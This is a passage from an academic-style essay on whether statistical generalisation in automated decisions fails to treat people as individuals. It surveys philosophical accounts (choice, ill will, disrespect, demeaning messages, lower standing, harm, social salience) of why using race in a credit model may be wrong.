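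Beeghly objects to this definition with the case of a bigot who rides a bus past Dewey's, sees the protesters and silently thinks that they are degenerate paedophiles. He grew up in a closed sect that kept out other information, and he cannot get off the bus to talk to anyone. He has used all the information reasonably available to him, so he treats the protesters as individuals on this definition, yet Beeghly thinks he obviously does something wrong. The definition is also easier to meet the more sheltered a person's life has been.

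This objection weakens the theory Beeghly is testing more than it weakens the argument about statistical discrimination. That theory says stereotyping is wrong *if and only if* it fails to treat someone as an individual. The bigot is a counterexample to the "only if", because his judgement is wrong for some other reason, such as contempt. The general objection to statistical discrimination depends only on the "if", the claim that people do wrong whenever they fail to treat someone as an individual. This is compatible with there being other wrongs. As Beeghly notes, Lippert-Rasmussen himself does not think that failing to treat people as individuals is inherently wrong, and he explains wrongful discrimination by its harm. One could also reply that the definition concerns treatment, and the man on the bus only thinks about the protesters.

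Her other objection is harder to answer. Suppose Fatima forms a view about a cup in her cupboard without using all the relevant information she could easily get. She has failed to treat the cup as an individual under the definition, but she has not wronged it. The definition therefore cannot explain why people are owed this treatment and cups are not. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson makes a similar complaint, which Munch and Knudsen quote with approval in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. He thinks Lippert-Rasmussen turns a concern about a particular way of relating badly to someone into a general demand for "epistemic conscientiousness," meaning care with evidence.

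A definition of treating someone as an individual need not explain why doing so matters, just as one can define lying without explaining why it is wrong. But the general objection does need an explanation, because one of its premises is that failing to treat people as individuals is always wrong. If the reason is that careless judgements cause harmful mistakes, the objection becomes the comparison of errors and costs that Binns reached in 2017 without appealing to individuality.

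### Giving weight to people's own choices

In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson argues that treating someone as an individual requires respect for a morally important property of persons, which he explains through the idea of autonomy, roughly a person's capacity to direct their own life. He argues that this requirement does not forbid generalising from experience. Beeghly quotes two conditions from his later work. The *character condition* requires anyone judging a person to give reasonable weight to evidence of how that person has used their autonomy to shape their life, if the evidence is relevant and reasonably available. The *agency condition* forbids judging someone's choices in a way that disparages their capacity to choose.

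Beeghly explains the agency condition with the example of a woman at a party. Someone who expects her to pick up a baby, believing that biology compels women to love babies, disparages her capacity to choose by treating her as if she had no say in the matter. Expecting it because most women at parties do so doesn't disparage that capacity, since it leaves open that she will choose not to. Beeghly points out that the condition has to be this narrow, because otherwise every prediction based on group membership would violate it and the problem of absurdity would return.

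On this account, an employer that ignores the smoker's ten years of good attendance violates the character condition, because turning up every day is part of what she has made of her life. An employer that thinks smokers have no control over their habit and cannot get through a shift violates the agency condition. An employer that relies on average absence rates because it has no other evidence violates neither. Smoking itself is awkward evidence of character. People usually start by choice, but most smokers want to stop and few manage it at the first attempt, so the fact that a person smokes today may reveal little about what she wants her life to be.

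The traveller did not choose his country of birth, and nationality often reveals nothing about how a person has lived. If the officer can see that the man has spent twenty years as a doctor and has crossed the same border forty times, the character condition requires the officer to give those facts reasonable weight. If the officer knows only the man's nationality, he can search everyone from that country and still meet this condition. He can also meet the agency condition, because thinking a man slightly more likely to be a terrorist does not mean denying that he can choose.

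With the credit model, the character condition separates inputs that the previous definition treated alike. Years of careful repayment reflect what the applicant has done with her life, while her sex and first language do not. Training weights inputs by how well they help to predict repayment, regardless of whether they reflect choices, so a model could rely heavily on a postcode and lightly on a long repayment record. A lender could use Eidelson's character condition to object to that model even if it was accurate. The condition is less helpful with the hundreds of small inputs. For example, the time of day at which someone applies for a loan is a choice, but hardly one that shapes a life. The agency condition has little relevance to the model itself, which has no attitude to anyone's capacity to choose, although the people who designed it or rely on it may have one.

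Beeghly thinks the bigot again meets Eidelson's conditions for treating people as individuals. He cannot get evidence about the protesters' lives from a moving bus, so he satisfies the character condition. He may also believe that gay people have freely chosen to act on perverted desires. In believing this, he insults their choices but credits them with the capacity to choose, so he satisfies the agency condition too. The earlier reply still works, because Eidelson does not claim that all wrongful discrimination involves failing to treat people as individuals. He thinks it can also be wrong because it is harmful, or disrespectful in other ways.

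Munch and Knudsen raise a different problem with explaining individuality by autonomy alone. Wrongly locking someone up disregards their autonomy, but it would be odd for the prisoner to complain that the jailer had disregarded their individuality. If the two complaints differ, individuality must involve something besides autonomy. Munch and Knudsen propose that treating people as individuals means taking proper notice of their *agency*, their capacity to act on their own beliefs, desires and intentions. On this view, judging someone by race or sex alone, with no evidence about what that person believes, wants or intends, disregards their individuality. The officer who looks only at nationality would probably disregard it too, even if he had no other information. But Munch and Knudsen take no direct stand on what makes stereotyping wrong, so their account does not show that the officer should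 not have relied on nationality.

Eidelson's account also does not support keeping race out of every decision. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he argues that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them. If a woman built a business in a town where banks refused to lend to people of her race, someone who ignored her race would underestimate her achievement.

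Both definitions avoid the problem of absurdity, and Beeghly accepts that there may be a duty to treat people as individuals in some such sense. She concludes that the complaint's force always depends on other moral objections, such as disrespect, and that it applies to only some wrongful cases. In automated decisions, the use of statistics therefore does not by itself show a failure to treat people as individuals. It also matters what else the decision-maker could have learned, and what the person had done that the decision-maker ignored.

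### Judging each case on its own merits

Lawyers have an older and more demanding ideal, *individual justice*, which holds that each case should be judged on its own merits and not by generalisation from earlier cases. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, traces it to Aristotle's remark that one cannot always speak correctly about human behaviour in general terms. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

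Read strictly, this ideal rules out nearly every way of judging people. An employer who phones the smoker's last workplace is still generalising, by assuming that people who turned up for one job will turn up for the next. A border officer who had learned nothing from earlier travellers would have no reason to search one person rather than another, and the credit model could not run. Schauer's point about tests also applies to human decision-makers, so the strict reading has the same problem as a rule against ever judging by group membership.

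A weaker and more plausible reading allows the decision-maker to draw on experience but requires openness to facts and reasons that no rule anticipated. The smoker could explain that she works alone from home and that nobody pays for her cigarette breaks. The traveller could explain why he bought a one-way ticket, and the borrower could show that her bank caused the late payment. A loan officer can listen to explanations like these and decide that they matter, which a model with fixed inputs cannot do, however many inputs it has.

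A large number of inputs can hide this difference. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions allow about 8.6 billion combinations of answers, more than there are people alive, so a model with a thousand inputs may never score two people with the same profile. Even if an applicant's profile is unique, her score still comes from what happened to other people who shared some of her answers, and nobody has considered her case on its merits.

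### Why individual fairness is also about groups

Computer scientists have a similarly named requirement, *individual fairness*, which means that people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar outcomes. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012 because they worried about rules based only on group totals. A college could admit the right share of each group by choosing at random within the group, which would be unfair to better applicants who missed out. To apply individual fairness, the college needs a measure of how similar any two applicants are.

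Binns argues that this does not deliver individual justice. Once the college has chosen its features and its measure of similarity, everyone at the same point gets the same decision, based on what earlier applicants at that point did. In effect, each point is a very small group, so the policy still generalises, though more finely than a rule about race or sex.

Many researchers also think that individual fairness conflicts with *group fairness*, which requires some kind of statistical equality between groups such as men and women. Binns denies that they conflict in principle. He imagines a college with applicants from two groups, A and B, where group A has lower average scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Suppose the college concludes that obstacles faced by members of group A cost them 100 points on average, so it treats an A applicant with 1500 as similar to a B applicant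 with 1600. If it admits everyone whose score is equivalent to at least 1550 in group B, an A applicant with 1500 gets in and a B applicant with 1540 does not. By the college's measure the A applicant is better qualified, though the B applicant may complain of losing a place to someone less qualified.

If the college instead thinks the gap comes from how hard people chose to study, it can compare the raw scores. Binns also matches each belief with a group measure. *Statistical parity* requires the college to accept the same share of applicants from each group. *Equal calibration* requires its predictions to mean the same thing in each group, so that among applicants with a predicted 70 per cent chance of graduating, about 70 per cent of each group graduate.

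| The college's belief about the gap in scores | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices explain it | Compare raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust obstacles explain it | Compare adjusted scores | Statistical parity |

On Binns's account, someone who wants raw scores will clash with someone who wants statistical parity because they disagree about why the scores differ. Two people who agree about the cause can each pick a measure from either column without much conflict.

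This works best for the two extreme beliefs in the table. Suppose the gap is 150 points and the college attributes 100 of them to unjust obstacles. Adjusting by 100 points would still leave group A with fewer places, while statistical parity would remove the difference. The college would have to choose between the two measures even though it had settled the facts.

The adjustment is also a group generalisation. An applicant from group A who had private tutors gets the same 100 points as one who worked nights to support her family. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, the college should ask applicants about their circumstances if it reasonably can. Binns gives an example closer to this approach, in which two people have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language and may therefore be more able.

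Phelps's employer also used the applicant's group to interpret a score, but with the reverse effect. At a reliability of 0.5, Ida's 70 became an estimate of 60 and Karl's became 65. Suppose instead that Ida's group scores 50 on average only because the test understates every member's skill by 10 points. The group's average skill is then 60, the same as in Karl's group. Ida's 70 should be corrected to 80, and averaging that with 60 gives an estimate of 70, which is higher than Karl's. The employer cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct. Ida's prospects therefore depend on what the employer believes about the cause of the gap, and judging her and Karl "as individuals" would not establish that cause.

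Binns admits that such beliefs are hard to establish and that people may reasonably dispute a college's right to act on them. He adds that if the aim is to treat people as individuals, organisations should perhaps reconsider using machine learning for those decisions.

### Who gets a human decision

If a model cannot provide individual justice, an organisation might add a person who can. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. He separates it from consistency, which requires the same answer in like cases, and from non-discrimination, and asks how an organisation can respect all three. The three can easily conflict. For example, if one loan officer forgives a late payment after hearing the explanation and another does not, two similar borrowers get different answers.

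The case for having people decide instead of models is strongest when the model has a fixed list of inputs, as credit models typically do. Not all automated systems have this limit. A language model can read an applicant's letter and respond to a reason that nobody listed in advance. Someone who thinks only people can provide individual justice would need a different argument, such as that a person can take responsibility for departing from a rule. Saying that the language model learned from other people's cases would not be enough, since loan officers learn that way too.

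Binns also warns that people may receive human judgement unevenly, which would create a new inequality. Suppose a lender lets refused applicants ask for a human review, and the reviewer overturns one in three of the refusals reviewed. If 30 per cent of refused graduates ask but only 6 per cent of other refused applicants do, then 10 per cent of the refused graduates end up with a loan and 2 per cent of the others, even if the reviewer is fair to everyone who asks.

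One way to treat people as individuals is to send their cases to a human reviewer when the model describes them badly, instead of waiting for them to complain. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) proposes a way to identify these people. People report which facts about themselves they consider relevant to the decision. The developers keep the facts that enough people report and calculate how many of each person's facts the model covers. A human can then review the cases of people with low coverage.

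They tried this on 400 invented people with 570 possible features. After they dropped the features reported by fewer than 2 per cent of people, about 240 remained, including only one of the 300 features peculiar to a few people. On average, the model covered 93.5 per cent of the features reported by members of the largest group, but only 70.8 per cent for the smallest group, which made up about 5 per cent of the population. Of 100 new people, the method marked two as poorly represented, both from the smallest group.

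Elstner and Potthast built these differences into their data, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. The example shows how a model with hundreds of inputs can describe most people well and a minority badly. Keeping every feature may not solve this, because rare features give the model too few cases to learn from. In their test, accuracy was 68.8 per cent with nearly all the features and 71.7 per cent with the shorter list, though the difference is smaller than their reported margin of error. The method also assumes that people describe themselves truthfully and completely, but a loan applicant who knows that unusual answers lead to a human reviewer has a reason to invent some.

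### How people object to being generalised about

These definitions come from philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how members of the public react to automated decisions. They interviewed 19 people in a small British city, each of whom thought aloud while working through 15 fictional cases in which a computer had decided against someone. The cases covered loans, promotions, car insurance, frozen bank accounts and which passengers to move off an overbooked flight.

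Most cases came with one of four kinds of explanation, while those in a control condition came with none. Some explanations listed how much each input had counted for or against the person, and some described what would have had to be different for a better result. Others gave statistics about people of the same age, sex or job. The last kind described the most similar earlier customer. For example, when Sarah did not get the cheapest car insurance, her explanation described Claire, a driver with a similar record who had an accident within the following year.

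Many participants objected to using statistics to judge people. One said that refusing a man a promotion on this basis was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignored his actual ability. Another said that comparing someone with other people was unfair because "he isn't the same person." Taken at face value, these are objections to all generalising. Other remarks fit the narrower definitions better. "I think the bank ought to know a bit more about you," said one participant, which is close to Lippert-Rasmussen's view. Another pointed out that people do not choose their gender or where they are born, which is closer to Eidelson's. One participant accepted a refusal because the applicant had already failed to repay debts, and so was content to generalise from a person's own past.

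Not all participants objected to inferences from group averages. One understood why a young man had to pay more for car insurance, since young men have more accidents, and thought that accurate inferences could be "statistically fair." Another wanted the lender to consider the ability to repay rather than the characteristics of people who had failed to repay. But a lender can only infer that ability, and the inference still depends on information about other borrowers.

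Binns and colleagues then ran two online studies, in which people rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair." In the larger study, 325 people in five groups each judged 12 cases, and each group saw only one kind of explanation or none. The kind of explanation made little difference to their ratings. In the smaller study, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same refused loan or insurance quote, and their ratings did depend on the explanation. They most consistently gave the lowest ratings to the comparison with a similar customer, especially compared with the explanation of what would have changed the result.

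One possible reason is that a story like Claire's makes the generalisation obvious, whereas "you would have got the loan with £2,000 more income" hides it. Both explanations could describe the same model and the same inference from other borrowers. People may also dislike the comparison because one customer looks like very weak evidence, or because it gives them nothing to act on. The study cannot separate these reasons. Its online part compared explanations, but participants were not asked whether they objected to generalising as such, so it does not show how common that objection is. The refusals were also imaginary, the interviewees came from an affluent university city and were 29 on average, and almost twice as many women as men took part online.

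In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach later asked how fair people find government decisions in policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and varied how much of the decision a human made. This tests people's views of the decision-maker more directly than their views of generalising, since human officials generalise too. Elstner and Potthast cite research in which people judged a feature unfair when it seemed unreliable or irrelevant to the decision, and in which different people chose different features to represent themselves. Using better features could resolve objections to particular ones, but if people disagree about which features are better, no single list will satisfy everyone it describes.

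## Why race or sex might differ from smoking

If a tax agency may generalise about home-office claims, then when generalising from race or sex is wrong, it must be wrong for some further reason. A good explanation would show why rejecting a Black applicant because of accurate racial statistics seems worse than rejecting a smoker because of accurate statistics about smokers. It would also have to account for religion, which people can adopt or leave but discrimination laws usually protect, and age, which nobody chooses but insurers openly use to set prices.

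A harder case, and one closer to machine learning, is a lender whose credit model uses race as an input. Suppose that race makes the predictions more accurate, and that nobody at the company dislikes any group or thinks less of it. On some accounts the lender acts wrongly, on others it does not, and on the rest the answer depends on facts the lender may never have checked.

### Whether people chose the feature

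The most obvious answer is that people choose to smoke but do not choose their race or sex. This answer draws on *luck egalitarianism*, the view that inequalities are acceptable when they result from free choices and informed risks, but not when they result from sheer luck. Binns uses this view to ask which inputs a fair model may use, with the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Most of the controversy about COMPAS concerned its different effects on Black and white defendants, though race was not an input. Binns focuses instead on inputs such as high crime rates in a defendant's family, social circle or neighbourhood. One objection to these inputs is that they correlate with race. But a white defendant whose brothers have criminal records could also complain that the tool raises his score for something he did not choose.

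On this view, the lender should remove race from its model, however much accuracy it loses. The lender and motor insurers should also remove age, but few people would go that far. Wachter (2022) points out in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that laws against child labour also treat people differently because of their age, and nearly everyone approves of them. Mathematical talent is also partly a matter of luck, but an engineering firm may surely look for it.

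In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fair machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan point out that an objection to religious discrimination cannot rest on people having no control over their religion. Wachter argues that nobody should have to give up their faith to get a job, even if they could, and makes the same point about pregnancy. This is plausible, but it bases the objection on how valuable the choice is rather than on whether the person had one.

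The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson raised a related objection to luck egalitarianism in general. If someone chooses to give up paid work to look after a disabled parent, a strict luck egalitarian would leave her to bear the lost income. Binns extends this objection to risk scores. A person might stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it, and a tool that raised his score because of his address would penalise him for helping. Binns also cites Jens Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen, who would hold people responsible for creating disadvantages but not for choosing who bears them. On that view, the carer would not be held responsible for her lost income, because she only took on part of a disadvantage she did not create.

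Even where choice should count, it is hard to separate from circumstance. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives the example of a wealthy student who works hard, but whose wealth affects her effort. Likewise, anyone who would treat smokers differently because they chose to smoke has to decide how much of a forty-year-old's habit is still a choice.

### Ill will

Perhaps the difference lies in why people generalise. Employers who turned away Black applicants have often despised them, whereas an employer who turns away smokers usually wants fewer sick days. Binns describes several philosophers, including Thomas Scanlon and Annabelle Lever, as holding that discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's hostility towards certain groups or preference for others. This view explains why religious discrimination is wrong even when people choose their faith, since people have been hated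 for their faith whether or not they chose it. It also explains why age-based motor insurance pricing seems acceptable, since insurers aren't hostile to nineteen-year-olds.

But the lender has nothing against Black borrowers either, and its model has no attitudes, so Binns thinks these accounts apply to automated decisions only in special cases. Defenders of the accounts can blame biased or careless developers, or they can point to the training data. Philosophers such as Margaret Gilbert and Philip Pettit argue that a suitably organised group can be responsible for a collective judgement. A model trained on thousands of past hiring decisions also combines many people's judgements. Binns suggests that if hostility shaped those judgements, one may criticise the model on the same ground.

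*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes an employee who wanted a selection program to reach the same decisions as earlier human selectors, so he or she gave negative weights to women and non-white applicants. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors." The employee may not have disliked anyone, but the selectors' prejudice still affected who got through.

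The lender's case is different if its training data record only whether people repaid, because a missed payment is a fact about a bank account, while a manager's rating is a judgement that may be hostile. Past hostility may have left some borrowers poorer and so less able to pay, but an objection based on that would concern the causes of the statistics, not anyone's attitude today.

Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, separates the employer's attitude from what the model does. One employer trains a screening model with gender as an input because they want to avoid hiring women. Another has no such wish but includes gender without realising what will follow. The two models can be identical and reject the same women. Thomsen also considers a version of each case in which the model uses only stand-ins for gender, such as height. Thomsen thinks all four models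 discriminate in some form.

In another of Thomsen's cases, a misogynist tries to avoid hiring women by favouring applicants from certain schools and with certain hobbies. His ideas about which hobbies women have are so outdated that the policy does not disadvantage them. Attitudes matter for judging the people who choose a model, but they are a poor guide to which models treat applicants wrongly.

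### Disrespect

On Eidelson's broader account, discrimination can be wrongful without hostility. Thomsen (2023) explains in *No Disrespect* that, for Eidelson, respecting people as equals means giving their interests the same weight as anyone else's unless there is a good reason to discount them. A decision-maker can fail to do this through neglect. If the lender investigates whenever its model refuses many reliable white borrowers, but never checks how many reliable Black borrowers it refuses, it disrespects the Black borrowers even though nobody there dislikes them.

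A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* shows why some philosophers think harm cannot fully explain why discrimination is wrong. A man fires an employee because she is a woman, but convincingly blames her work. She finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns his real motive, and the position of women in general stays the same. He still seems to have wronged her. Thomsen, who wants to abandon the disrespect account, thinks such motives reveal the man's character and how much blame he deserves, but do not make the act itself worse.

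Thomsen also imagines two agents who discriminate in the same way on statistical grounds. One believes that the people affected are her moral equals and the other believes that they are inferior, but neither belief affects what the agents do. Thomsen argues that it would be very strange to call only one of these acts disrespectful. Eidelson can agree, because on his account disrespect depends on how much weight the agents give to people's interests when they decide. Thomsen rejects that version too, partly because it condemns some people who treat everyone alike but for a disrespectful reason.

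Even if the account survives these objections, it does little to distinguish race from smoking. The lender could give every applicant's interests equal weight and still find that race improves its predictions, and then it need not have disrespected anyone. But an employer who does not care how many hard-working smokers he turns away does disrespect them. The same applies to religion and age, because people can neglect someone's interests because of any feature.

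Cullity and Wodak's 2025 proposal does distinguish between groups. According to the encyclopedia, they hold that a bad attitude does not generally make a permissible act wrong, but it does when someone expresses it by discriminating against a marginalised group, because such acts are part of the group's low standing. This would explain why contempt for a Black applicant is worse than contempt for a smoker, but the lender has no contempt for anyone.

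### Demeaning messages

A rule against Black applicants may be an insult in a way that a rule against smokers is not. In a 2008 book, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that whether it does so depends on history and convention, not on anyone's intention. The encyclopedia gives the example of firing someone because she is a woman, which demeans her because employers have long used sex to deny women equal standing. Firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would not demean her. Hellman adds that only someone with power over others, such as an employer or lender, can demean them. The encyclopedia questions this condition, since a male student can apparently demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group.

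A rule against smokers conveys a low opinion of smoking, but not usually of the smoker's worth as a person. Religion fits the account, since states and employers have often treated members of some faiths as inferior. For age, the account gives different answers for different practices, which seems right. A surcharge for young drivers doesn't demean anyone, but refusing to interview anyone over fifty-five may well be demeaning.

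Hellman's account also suits automated decisions, because it does not require the decision-maker to intend anything. *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* applies it to algorithms and adds that a decision can demean people who never find out how the system treated them. The lender therefore probably does wrong, at least in a country where banks once turned Black customers away openly, and its model's accuracy does not excuse it. One might doubt that a single weight among a thousand, which no applicant ever sees, expresses anything. A defender of Hellman could answer that the practice's meaning depends on how a reasonable person who knew of it would interpret it, and that such a person would easily see lowering people's scores for being Black as demeaning.

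A more basic difficulty is whether an act's meaning can make it wrong by itself. The encyclopedia gives the example of a tourist who utters a slur without knowing what it means. If it hurts nobody and she could not have known, it is unclear why saying it was wrong. If it hurts someone, or she should have known, the hurt or her carelessness seems to explain the wrong. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni replies that demeaning treatment does a harm of its own, because people need others to recognise their identity as valuable.

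### Lower standing and lost freedom

The philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks that discrimination can be wrong for several reasons. In *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, a chapter of her book *Faces of Inequality*, she describes three ways in which it can fail to treat someone as an equal, any one of which is enough to make it wrong:

- It can lower a group's standing in society as a whole, so that its members have less authority, others believe them less readily, and institutions are built around other people's needs.
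- It can take away *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to decide such things as where to live or work without always having to count some trait of one's own as a cost.
- It can deny a *basic good*, something a person needs in order to be, and to be seen as, a full participant in society.

If the lender refuses a Black woman because of her race, she may suffer all three. The refusal adds to many others, she learns to expect refusals when she makes plans, and without credit she may be unable to buy a home. Smokers are burdened too, but smoking does not give them less authority or credibility across society. Deliberative freedom also explains the case of religion better than choice did. A believer who has to treat her faith as a handicap in every application is less free, whether she chose the faith or grew up in it. Young drivers pay more, but only for a few years and mostly in one area of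 life. On Moreau's account, then, the lender may well do wrong even if its intentions are good and its predictions accurate.

Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, doubts that lost freedom works as a separate explanation. People have no right to be free of every burden, so Moreau asks whether a burden reflects the person's own choices or other people's assumptions about who she is. Hellman tries this test on a Muslim employee who has to work at prayer time. Moreau thinks the employee has a right to deliberative freedom here, but not when she asks the public to help pay for a pilgrimage. Hellman cannot see how the test separates the two cases, since both prayer and pilgrimage may be religious duties and supporting either one burdens other people.

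Hellman has a similar worry about basic goods. Moreau's main example is the failure to supply safe drinking water to remote Indigenous communities in Canada. Denying anyone safe water is wrong, but Hellman suspects that this failure is also *discriminatory* because it expresses something demeaning, given old stereotypes of Indigenous people as dirty. Smith (2024), in *Pluralist Theories of Wrongful Discrimination*, argues that Moreau is mistaken to present all three wrongs as failures to treat people as equals, and suggests that a pluralist theory may be unnecessary.

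Hellman does think the theory explains how a justified policy can leave someone with a complaint. A man named Wackenheim earned his living from "dwarf-tossing," in which people threw him for entertainment, until a ban ended it. The ban may be justified because the practice encourages people to see those with dwarfism as objects. But the ban cost him his work, and Moreau holds that he still has an objection. Similarly, even if the lender could justify using race, the applicants it refused might still have a complaint.

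### Harm to people who are already badly off

Lippert-Rasmussen gives a simpler explanation, that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that harm matters more when it falls on people who are already undeservedly worse off, and that much of it builds up from many small acts across society.

On this account, the lender's accuracy is one benefit to weigh against the costs. Suppose that using race saves its other customers $100,000 a year in interest, while the additional Black applicants it refuses lose $80,000. If every dollar counts equally, the lender should use race. If a dollar lost by the refused applicants counts one and a half times as much because they are worse off, their loss comes to $120,000 and the lender should leave race out. The result depends on the weight, which the account does not specify.

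If the concern is harm to disadvantaged groups, race differs from smoking only in degree, since smokers are also poorer than average. This agrees with Voigt's objection to the hiring policies. Age-based pricing is mostly acceptable on this view, because people who pay the young driver's rate usually live to pay the lower one. Religion is a harder case, because a poor religious minority gets strong protection and a prosperous one gets much less, yet a rich man who loses a job because of his faith surely has a complaint. The view may also count too much as discrimination. According to the encyclopedia, people with low intelligence tend to be poorer, but it seems odd to call a university's preference for intelligent applicants discrimination.

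The woman who was fired for her sex and then found a better job is a problem for this account because she is no worse off. Lippert-Rasmussen can say that the employer showed a bad character. Another defender, Richard Arneson, suggests that discrimination can be wrong because it breaks a rule that reduces harm overall, even if breaking the rule does no harm in a particular case.

Another objection is that one employer's decision barely affects a nationwide gap. Automation weakens this objection. Wachter cites Kathleen Creel and Hellman, who argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not usually a moral concern, but that shutting people out on a large scale needs a justification. An applicant whom one loan officer turns down can try another bank, unless every bank buys the same score.

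### Social salience and groups that exist only inside a model

Several of these accounts depend on how a society sees a group. Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group *socially salient* if perceived membership is "important to the structure of social interactions across a wide range of social contexts." Race, sex and religion qualify, but left-handedness does not. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan remark that an employer who rejects left-handed applicants may just be acting arbitrarily. If handedness determined people's chances across society, it would deserve special concern, as race does. Smoking falls somewhere in between. Wachter reports legal scholar Iyiola Solanke's view that society does not stigmatise smokers severely enough for them to need legal protection.

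Salience alone does not make a generalisation wrong. Age is salient, but insurers charge by age and few people object. Men and white people also belong to salient groups, so an account based on salience covers them too, whereas one based on group disadvantage does not. Lippert-Rasmussen includes salience in his definition of discrimination. He treats discrimination in this sense as a fallible sign of wrongdoing and uses harm to explain why it is wrong.

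Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, gives a reason why salience matters. Two countries could have the same spread of incomes, but with most poor people being of the same race in only one of them. In that country, poor people often live near one another and rely on the same networks, so one person's bad luck makes things worse for the rest. If their race also carries a stigma, the public sympathizes less and does less to help them. Accurate selection tends to make such patterns worse, because people who have had fewer opportunities have on average fewer of the qualifications employers want. Eidelson's objection would therefore apply even to an omniscient employer who always picked the best candidates, if those candidates were disproportionately white and male.

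The lender cannot answer this objection by showing that its predictions are accurate. Removing race from the model doesn't answer it either if the refusals still fall mainly on Black applicants, because the objection is to the pattern of outcomes rather than the input. By the same reasoning, using race could even be an improvement if it made the refusals fall less heavily on Black applicants.

Machine learning also produces groups that no society recognises. Wachter's examples include people who click in similar ways and people whose photos share certain pixels. Members do not know they belong, may belong only briefly, and do not carry the group's label from one part of life to another. Wachter applies Solanke's ten-question checklist, whose questions include whether a mark serves as a social label and whether the people who bear it have little social power. She finds it highly unlikely that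 these groups would count as stigmatised.

Suppose the lender's model refuses people who scroll through the application form in a certain rhythm, because people who scroll that way default more often. The accounts treat this group very differently from a racial one:

| Account | Is it wrong to refuse these applicants? |
|---|---|
| Lack of choice | Yes, if they cannot control how they scroll |
| Ill will | No, since nobody can be hostile to a group that nobody knows about |
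| Disrespect | Only if the lender gives their interests too little weight |
| Demeaning message | No, since scrolling has no social meaning |
| Lower standing | No, since they have no shared position in society |
| Lost freedom | Hardly, since they cannot plan around a trait they are unaware of |
| Harm | Perhaps, especially if they are poor or many lenders use the same model |

If every bank refuses someone because of how she scrolls, she suffers a serious setback, but most of these accounts give her little basis for complaint. Moreau thinks a government that leaves a random set of citizens without a basic good fails to treat them as equals but does not discriminate against them, because they share no trait. People who scroll alike do share a trait, but their complaint may also be more about losing access to credit than about discrimination. Wachter proposes a new theory of harm for groups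 like these, which she calls artificial immutability. If that way of scrolling turned out to be common among people with a disability that affects their hands, the refusals would fall on a socially salient group.

### One wrong or several

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan review six accounts of why discrimination is wrong, including prejudice, disrespect and lack of control, and conclude that none is complete. Beeghly reaches a similar conclusion about stereotyping in her book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, which examines the failure to treat people as individuals, prejudice, harm, disrespect, and the loss of equality and freedom. According to Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, Beeghly finds that each can be part of wrongful stereotyping but that none captures all of its wrongs, a position called *radical pluralism*. In a summary of the book, Beeghly (2025) writes that the wrongs in these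 cases cluster for systematic reasons.

This fits the contrast between race and smoking well. When a racist employer turns someone away, the rejection usually involves contempt, insult, lower standing and serious harm together. Turning away a smoker may be hard on a poor person who is trying to quit, but it seldom involves contempt, insult or lower standing. The contrast need not be absolute, since a hospital that publicly humiliated the smokers it rejected would be more like the racist employer.

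Puddifoot admires the book but doubts that radical pluralism can settle disputes. Beeghly relies heavily on the testimony of people who have experienced stereotyping. But she defines stereotyping so broadly that everyone has experienced it, and giving some people's testimony more weight would require already having a view about which stereotyping is worst. Beeghly also allows that the benefits of stereotyping can sometimes outweigh its wrongs. Two people may therefore agree that an act was disrespectful but disagree about whether it was wrong overall, and Puddifoot thinks the theory gives them no way to resolve this.

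People could disagree about the lender in this way. It has no ill will and may have given everyone's interests equal weight. But it lowers Black applicants' scores in a way that has an ugly history, it may worsen a group's standing, and its refusals may fall on the people who would be hurt most by them. A pluralist can list these complaints but has no rule for how serious they must be before the lender should stop. Accounts based on a single wrong can give a firmer answer, but some of those answers are hard to accept. If only unchosen features mattered, insurers would have to stop charging by age. If only ill will mattered, the lender could continue without considering how its refusals affect applicants.

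## Correlations that come from injustice or from the decisions themselves

When a lender uses race to predict default, accurate predictions show that the two are correlated in its records, but not why. If Black borrowers default more often because employers pay them less for the same work, the lender's figures are correct, but the correlation is a result of injustice.

Lippert-Rasmussen wrote in a 2014 book, in a passage that Binns quotes, that "statistical facts are often facts about how we choose to act." If racial profiling of criminal suspects in the United States works at all, he argued, it may work because of things that the white majority does or fails to do. The majority would then have to justify making the statistic true before using it to justify a policy. Similarly, a city that closed the only bus line to a district would be in no position to refuse to hire people from that district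 for often arriving late, even if they did.

The remark is strongest against those who helped create the facts, as the city did. A lender that opened last year did not set anyone's wages, so it could reply that "we" does not include it.

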